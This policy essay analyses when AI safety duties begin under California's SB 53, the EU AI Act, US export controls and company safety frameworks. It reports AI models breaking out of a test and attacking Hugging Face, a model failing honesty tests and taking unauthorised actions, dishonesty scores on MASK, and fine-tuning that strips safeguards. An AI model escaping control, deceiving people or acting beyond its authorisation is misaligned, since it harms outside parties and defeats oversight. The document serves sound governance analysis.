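The new definition of an incident matters more than the extension to earlier stages. SB 53's reporting duty already applied before deployment, so extending it to earlier stages without changing the definition would have made little difference in July. OpenAI's wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it arguably leaves out a model that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information.

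OpenAI had its own reasons for the request. It was already paying for stronger safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, welcomed the request anyway. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

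Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to settle for the narrower law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the July attack. A testing requirement alone would not have prevented it, because the models escaped during a test. An audit might have found that the test environment was too weak, and a tested shutdown procedure might have limited the damage.

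None of the steps California has taken since then has yet changed what a developer must report. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up certification for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

On 18 September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He asked officials for recommendations on several changes to the law, including auditors working inside the laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models. He also asked how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that developers had recently reported.

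The recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). But Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 may not bind anyone until 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent.

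The gap in reporting is a particular problem for SB 53 because the law's main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by giving the state better information about AI risks. An autonomous attack on another company is extremely useful evidence, but the state had no right to a report on it. *Trust but Verify* also says that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

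### The European market as a trigger

California's reporting duty did not cover the July attack because the harm was too small. The EU AI Act defines harm more broadly but is less clear about whether a developer has any duty before a model reaches the market.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property or to someone's health, and the infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI system can cause the harm "directly or indirectly". The definition sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so a break-in that exposed people's private data could plausibly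 qualify.

To know whether a developer owes this duty, one has to follow three concepts in the Act:

- *Placing on the market* means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, for others to distribute or use.
- *Putting into service* includes supplying an AI system for the provider's "own use".
- The *research exceptions* exclude testing and development that take place before either of those events. They also exclude models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

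The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model connected to an interface, tools and data. "Own use" applies to systems, while for general-purpose models the Act's scope provision mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it can use a general-purpose model internally indefinitely without becoming subject to the duties on such models.

### Apollo Research's case for covering internal use

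Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, disputes that argument in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). It calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question, but concludes that the Act probably covers most internal deployment.

Suppose a Californian laboratory gives a new model access to its code and computers, and engineers in its Dublin office use the resulting system every day. The laboratory has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. Apollo gives three other grounds on which the Act might apply: the laboratory may have made the system available on the EU market for use in its own business, its Dublin staff are using the system, and they would be using its output in the EU even if the system ran in California.

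For the model inside the system, Apollo relies on Recital 97, which treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools and permissions before it can do useful work, so most internally deployed models would qualify. But recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and don't create obligations by themselves, so a court might decide that the scope provision leaves out internal models on purpose.

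Apollo reads the exception for scientific research narrowly, citing EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions on a laboratory scale rather than work aimed at developing a product. On this reading, a model that researchers train only to study how neural networks function would be exempt, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial model would not. This matters because AI research is one of the main things developers use their best models for.

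Apollo reads the Act as exempting experiments, training and testing done before a model is put to use inside or outside the company. If OpenAI had not yet put the July models to any other use, the test would seem to be exempt.

Zhang Ying, a Chinese legal commentator, goes further in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). She notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. She takes this to mean that the duties on testing, security and incident reporting depend on market entry, so they may not apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous it is. Zhang and Apollo would disagree about the engineers in Dublin but could well agree about the July test.

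### Whether OpenAI had to report in Europe

OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the Act may not have required this. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the view that it did, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

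Under the Act, whether a developer has to report a serious incident during testing can depend on whether the model is already on the market. If the developer already sells the model in Europe, it has to report the incident because it is the provider of a model on the market. If it is testing a new model that nobody has yet used for anything else, the duty may not have begun, even if the test goes wrong in the same way and does the same damage to an outside company.

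The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, partly solves this problem. Signatories promise to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, over a model's entire lifecycle. But Kwon and Casper point out that the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers.

The Commission has acted as though its powers are sufficient. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, shortly after the attack. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

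The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

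Voluntary reporting has already been patchy. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

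### Three gaps in the oversight of internal models

Unlike a test that goes wrong, everyday internal use may never produce an event that could trigger an obligation, even though it can carry more risk than a public chatbot. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often give staff versions of a model that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other models. In January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack, Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks treat internal use: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill. They found three gaps, which appear in all four to some degree.

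The most basic gap is uncertainty about what each law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for example, do not define "extensively." Suppose thirty researchers use one model to design training runs, while two thousand sales staff use another to draft emails. The research model has far more influence over what the company builds next, despite having far fewer users. A developer could reasonably call either use extensive, or neither. Since the developer first decides what the word means, it has some control over when the duty begins.

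Another gap arises because developers can change internal models continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further each day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. Customers normally discourage such continuous changes by demanding stable versions of a product. Inside the company, a model can go from experiment to essential tool without anyone deciding to deploy it.

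The last gap is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator may need to know how much compute the company used and what it does with its models, but it often can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York has partly solved this by making large developers register and renew every two years, though the register doesn't identify the models they use. California has no register. In the EU, developers owe detailed reports on a model only when they place it on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

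Kwon and Casper thought incident reporting would bring failures to regulators' attention, even if it revealed nothing about the normal operations that led up to them. The Hugging Face attack suggests they were slightly too optimistic about California, which did not require the failure to be reported even though it reached another company's systems.

They attribute these gaps mainly to assumptions that legislators carried over from product regulation, so this is largely a case of drift. Developers normally test models before releasing them, and nothing suggests that OpenAI ran its July test internally to avoid a legal duty. But the gaps also make avoidance easy, because a developer that wants to keep a new model from scrutiny can use it only for internal research, which may be its most valuable use anyway.

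One remedy would be to base duties on what an internal model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper think this would match the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's account. A threshold based on the total compute a company uses to run a model would be easier to check and harder to game. But it would match the risk less closely, since a model that writes emails for the sales staff might reach the threshold long before the research model did.

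### Keeping internal tests light

Developers have a good argument against heavy regulation of this early stage. To find a model's dangerous abilities before release, they have to give it difficult tasks and sometimes remove its safeguards. If every test required official approval or a public report, they would probably run fewer tests, or run them later. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Smaller developers would struggle most with the costs.

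This is a strong argument against requiring permission for each test, but a much weaker one against a duty to report when a test harms someone outside the company. A developer whose tests stay contained would have nothing to report. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. By comparison, American drug companies must give the regulator detailed plans before they test a new drug on people, long before they can sell it, because the test itself can hurt someone.

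A reporting duty can also exclude the bad behaviour that a test is meant to reveal. SB 53 already does this for deception, by excluding evaluations designed to produce it. The same approach would work for hacking. A developer should have to report a model that breaks into another company's network, but not one that breaks into a practice network the developer built for the test.

The harder problem is that a reporting duty may discourage developers from looking closely for incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its tests less carefully will discover and report fewer incidents. Newsom's September order refers to AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Requiring monitoring, as OpenAI proposes, would address this problem directly, but it is also one of the parts of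 OpenAI's request most likely to make testing slower and more expensive.

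## AI duties that depend on whether model weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. If it later finds that the model gives real help with making a weapon, it can fix only its own copy. Downloaders can also remove the safeguards. A little further training can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and downloaders can leave out the separate filters that many developers run on a model's inputs and outputs.

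There are good reasons to make a duty start at publication, but published weights also let researchers study a model and small companies adapt it without asking permission, so some laws exempt open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models have also been weaker than the best closed ones, which limits the extra danger from publishing them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the gap at about 15% and think it could keep shrinking.

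### What the EU's open-source exemption waives

The EU AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties for these models apply even if the model is open-source.

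| Duty under the EU AI Act | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Waived | Owed |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Waived | Owed |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Waived | Owed |
| Copyright policy | Owed | Owed |
| Public summary of training content | Owed | Owed |
| Risk assessment, security and incident reporting | Not required | Owed |

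The exemption is fairly sensible for ordinary models, because companies can download a published model and test it themselves, which partly replaces the waived documents. But they can't learn from the weights how the developer trained the model or what results it got in its own tests.

Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a firm claims the exemption but gives outsiders little of value, for example by withholding documentation, requiring a sign-up form or attaching a restrictive licence. They pointed out in June 2025 that the Act never defined a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines, published the next month, dealt with much of this. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence must grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Digital4Planet says a licence for non-commercial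 use only doesn't qualify. The provider also can't monetise the model, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes, though the guidelines are not legally binding.

A firm could still qualify while withholding something important for safety. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights, architecture and a short user guide under a permissive licence. On its own website, it runs the same model behind a filter that blocks requests about weapons, but it doesn't publish the filter. The firm appears to meet every condition. Yew and colleagues also imagine a firm publishing a model that is too expensive for most companies to run.

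There is little evidence that developers publish model weights to avoid duties under the Act, and the incentive looks weak. Estimates put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems, which is small compared with the value of a leading model's weights, so a developer is unlikely to give them away just to avoid that cost. More likely, developers that already want to publish will do the minimum needed to qualify for lighter duties.

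The greater danger comes from models just below the systemic-risk threshold, which keep getting more capable. The Commission can still designate one of them as posing systemic risk, but if the developer has already published the weights, designation won't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

### The American control on unpublished weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models to any country. According to JD Supra, it covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The Bureau feared that thieves or middlemen would pass the weights to hostile governments, and that advanced models would help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical or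 biological weapons.

An American developer that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company, but not to publish them for everyone, including that company and the Chinese military. The National Law Review explains that American export regulations don't apply to published software and technology in general, so the new control could not cover published weights either.

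The developer could also have sold the Brazilian company access through an API. The conditions for approved foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did not restrict API access unless the government placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. They also let these data centres fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of its original training compute. For this model, the limit is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

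The threshold could also rise. The control did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a company had published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer have covered any closed model below that figure. Guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download equally good ones, but a closed model could have been far better than the published one that exempted it, even with less training compute.

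A developer that chose an API would have served the Bureau's aim of preventing theft, because keeping the weights on well-guarded American servers protects them well. API access may still have defeated the rule's other aim, preventing misuse, because a hacker abroad can ask a hosted model for help without having the weights.

No developer ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, effective on 19 November 2026, formally removed most of the 2025 provisions, including the entry for model weights.

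### Treating access as an export

On 12 June 2026, between the announcement and the repeal, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

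Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the order's legal basis. Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Bureau itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

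Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay answers that a skilled engineer can also laboriously work out a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from this type of export. That answer seems right, given the regulations' wording.

Commerce had a stronger argument based on the purpose of the controls. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes, traditional export controls assume that an item moves from one country to another, whereas with a hosted model only access to its capability crosses the border. If the government's concern is what a foreign intelligence service can do with the model, it matters little where the weights are. Commerce's concern was plausible,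 but the word it relied on didn't fit that concern, as with the Federal Reserve's definition of a bank. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them.

### What a hosting company owes under three licences

Developers can also attach conditions to published weights through a licence. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as making weapons, and require anyone who shares a copy to impose the same restrictions. A company can avoid that second requirement by modifying a model and selling its answers without giving anyone a copy, which is the same problem the GPL had with web services.

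Suppose a company downloads a model, fine-tunes it to answer legal questions and runs it on its own servers for paying customers. What it owes depends on the licence:

- **DeepSeek-R1, under the MIT licence.** The company owes its customers nothing. The licence's only condition is to keep the copyright notice in copies of the software, and the company hands over no copies.
- **Llama 3.1, under Meta's Community License.** The company must display the words "Built with Llama", because this condition covers services that contain the model as well as copies. It must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
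- **Gemma 3, under Google's Gemma Terms of Use.** The company must put Google's use restrictions into its agreement with customers and tell them that the restrictions apply. Google's definition of distribution includes offering the model through an API or a website.

None of the three licences requires the company to share its modified weights. Google's terms cover remote use, as the AGPL does, but are meant to prevent misuse. Llama's licence also requires a company to ask for separate permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. That condition probably disqualifies the licence from the EU's exemption, since it denies some companies the right to use the model.

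License restrictions on use are weakest against the people regulators worry about most. Someone planning a crime can run a downloaded copy at home, where the licensor can't see it. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, the restrictions may bind only people who agreed to the terms, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may have no obligations to the developer.

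### Hosted fine-tuning and models trained on outputs

The same problem arises with safety testing. A law might require a developer, before it publishes a model's weights, to test what strangers could do with the model after retraining it. A developer that never publishes its weights wouldn't have to run this test, even if it lets strangers retrain the model on the developer's own computers.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads a file of example questions and answers. The developer's computers train the model on the file, and the customer then uses the adjusted version through an API. The weights never leave the developer's servers, but the customer has changed how the model behaves.

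Keeping a model's weights private doesn't by itself prevent customers from removing its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service broke its safeguards for less than $0.20. Harmless training data also weakened the models' safeguards, but to a lesser degree. The models are old and developers have since added checks, so the result doesn't show how easily the same attack would work today.

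Another company can also get much of a hosted model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models. If such a laboratory then publishes its copy, anyone can download a model with some of the original's abilities and perhaps none of its safeguards. The original developer has published nothing, so the imaginary law did not require it to test for this. It would be odd to call that avoidance, because the copying harms the developer. The laboratory would have to assess the copy it publishes, but only if the law applies where it operates.

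The American rule covered a more direct leak, the extraction of the weights themselves. In AGORA's copy, the rule required approved data centres to limit how quickly information could leave any interface to a controlled model. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the data centre had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined API. A limit on output would slow distillation but could not rule it out, because distillation needs only the model's ordinary answers.

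### The risks that hosting reduces

Hosting still greatly reduces some risks, because the developer can watch for suspicious requests, close a customer's account and correct a fault for every user at once. For example, Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in response to the June order. If it had published their weights, it could have stopped offering the models itself, but existing copies would have kept working.

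With hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps some of these advantages. It can inspect the customer's training file, test the adjusted model before allowing access, and continue running filters that the customer's training can't change. These measures help only if the developer takes them, and a duty tied to publication doesn't require them.

Hosting a model instead of publishing its weights does little to reduce other dangers. Thieves can still steal the weights, the developer's staff can misuse the model, and a customer can rely on a wrong answer about a medicine.

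Whether a developer that keeps its weights private is avoiding a duty to assess publication depends on why legislators wrote the duty. If they were concerned that published copies can't be recalled, hosting the model removes that danger and the assessment is unnecessary. If they wanted to know what the model can do once strangers have retrained it, letting customers fine-tune the hosted model leaves much of the danger in place, and the developer skips a test that is still needed. In either case, the developer may have an ordinary commercial motive, since most leading developers make their money by selling access.

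Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the everyday use of open and closed models poses foreseeable risks, so developers of both should have to reduce them. That is reasonable, but the timing has to differ, because a developer that hosts its model can retest and fix it after release, while one that publishes the weights has to find the serious problems beforehand.

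## Company safety promises tied to a model's release

AI companies made public promises about safety testing before most of these laws existed. Since 2023, the leading developers have promised to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Most of the promises apply when a company "releases" a model, or only to "frontier" models, and the company decides what those words cover. Some of these promises now have legal force because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write.

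### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release and to report publicly on what the models could do. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The reporting promise covered "all new significant model public releases within scope".

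Several terms in that scope can leave a dangerous model out. A model that a company shares with only a few customers may not count as a "public" release, and an update may not count as a "significant" one. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, nearly every leading model since then has been in scope. But if the frontier moves with each new model, a company that releases a model slightly weaker than a competitor's best doesn't have to report on it, even if it is far more dangerous than anything available in 2023.

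In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess risks before deploying a frontier model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Each company also promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The Seoul text covers earlier stages of development than the White House one, but "as appropriate" leaves the earlier assessments to each company's discretion, so deployment is the only fixed deadline for an assessment. The companies also promised public transparency but set no date for publishing results.

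### "Experimental" models and models below the frontier

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to free users within days, without publishing a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April.

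That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google may well be right about the testing, but the public had the model for three weeks without the results. Google had called earlier Gemini models experimental too, so it probably did not invent the label to delay this card. Calling a model experimental warns customers that it may change or fail, but doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it.

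The other question is whether a model is "frontier". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than the company's o3. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency.

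OpenAI's reading of "frontier" was defensible, since it had stronger models. But a model can be new, widely used and better at coding than its predecessors without being the strongest available. If a promise covers only frontier models, the public has to take the company's word that nothing important has changed in the others.

A company can also describe a new product as a mode of an existing model. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies. On 12 February 2026 Google updated "Deep Think", a mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material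 increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson replied that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is plausible but unproven, and it matters less than it may seem because Google's promise depended on performance, and the score had more than doubled. If Google did run the additional tests, it kept its promise to evaluate the model but again did not publish the results.

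### Previews and partner-only releases

By 2026 developers were giving some of their strongest models to selected organisations first, or only to them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but still published a long system card for it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June, at first only for users the US government had selected. OpenAI published a system card for the preview and another for the wider release in July.

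In these two cases, safety information was published even though the release was limited. SB 53 gives developers a reason to publish because it counts giving a model to a third party, such as a partner, for ordinary use as deployment. A promise that starts at "general availability", as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not have required anything for either preview.

With a staged launch, it can be hard to say when the release happened. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. It kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A company that has promised a report "at release" could treat either the limited launch or the wider one as the release,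 and might never count the version with the strongest abilities as released.

Release gates do sometimes stop a model. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is good evidence that a company will act on its own tests even when that means giving up a product launch. But a model that takes unauthorised actions can also do damage inside the company, and cancelling the launch does not by itself stop employees from using it.

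OpenAI had already moved one check earlier by introducing a mandatory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra "before broader internal deployment". That trigger is closer to when the danger begins, but OpenAI still decides how many employees make a deployment "broader".

### Thresholds that the company sets and measures

A company chooses both the event that triggers a test and the result that triggers a safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks, and every one earned less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

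xAI, the maker of the Grok models, did set a number. Gallagher describes a rule in its August 2025 framework that xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often act with little supervision, so dishonesty may be more dangerous in them. Her argument seems right, and a threshold loses most of its value if the company can add an exception after seeing the score. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may reflect real improvement, or xAI may have trained it until it just passed. The score alone can't settle which.

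OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models as "High" or "Critical" in several kinds of risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

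OpenAI answered that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

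The clarification narrowed the trigger, whatever the original text was meant to require. A High cyber rating had seemed to be enough, but now a model also needed a second ability, which OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI announced this reading in its report on the model that the reading excused. A company that had meant to require both conditions would have looked much more convincing if it had corrected the text beforehand.

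A similar question arose in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. Outside experts told Nolan (2026), in a *Fortune* article that month, that the attack may have put the models in a higher category, in which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development. But the pause depended on OpenAI agreeing that the models had reached that category.

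### How SB 53 gives force to a company's own triggers

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks a promise in its own framework may be breaking the law, but the law binds it only to the promise as written. If a framework requires an assessment before "external launch", the state can punish a company for launching a model externally without one, but can't use the framework to demand an assessment of a model used only inside the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

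OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers models that OpenAI has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". The internal cases concern the risk of models getting around oversight. OpenAI also chose the conditions on its duty to keep reports up to date. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it considers no update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models often could use that exception repeatedly, and the framework has no provision for a planned release that is delayed.

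OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, in part for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar split just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Act and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher criticises the compliance document for defining risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Companies have an ordinary legal reason to keep such a document short, since any sentence in it could lead to a penalty. But as a result, the state has the most difficulty enforcing the strictest promises.

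### The Midas Project's allegation of September 2026

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The alleged breaches involved the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's new framework uses numbered tiers to describe how serious a model's risks are, but OpenAI had published no tiers for these models. It had instead rated them under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

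| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's published rating for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High for biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Only a rating for AI self-improvement, below High |

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

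The allegation about the missing tier numbers is weak. OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments at launch, which is not quite a promise to publish the tier. For cyber risk, readers also lose little from the omission, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and described that rating in terms that closely resemble the framework's tier 3.

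Loss of control is a better ground for complaint. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, in its deployment report, the risk assessments it made under its framework. At Astra's launch, OpenAI published relevant results, including the finding that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic computer environments. But readers could not find OpenAI's overall judgement of how close the model came to evading human control. OpenAI could answer that its tiers for this risk are largely exploratory, and a court might accept that.

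California has since sued OpenAI, but mainly over the attack on Hugging Face, and the lawsuit does not settle the dispute over the missing tiers. In February the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it said it was investigating the July attack and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The lawsuit, filed on 16 November, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

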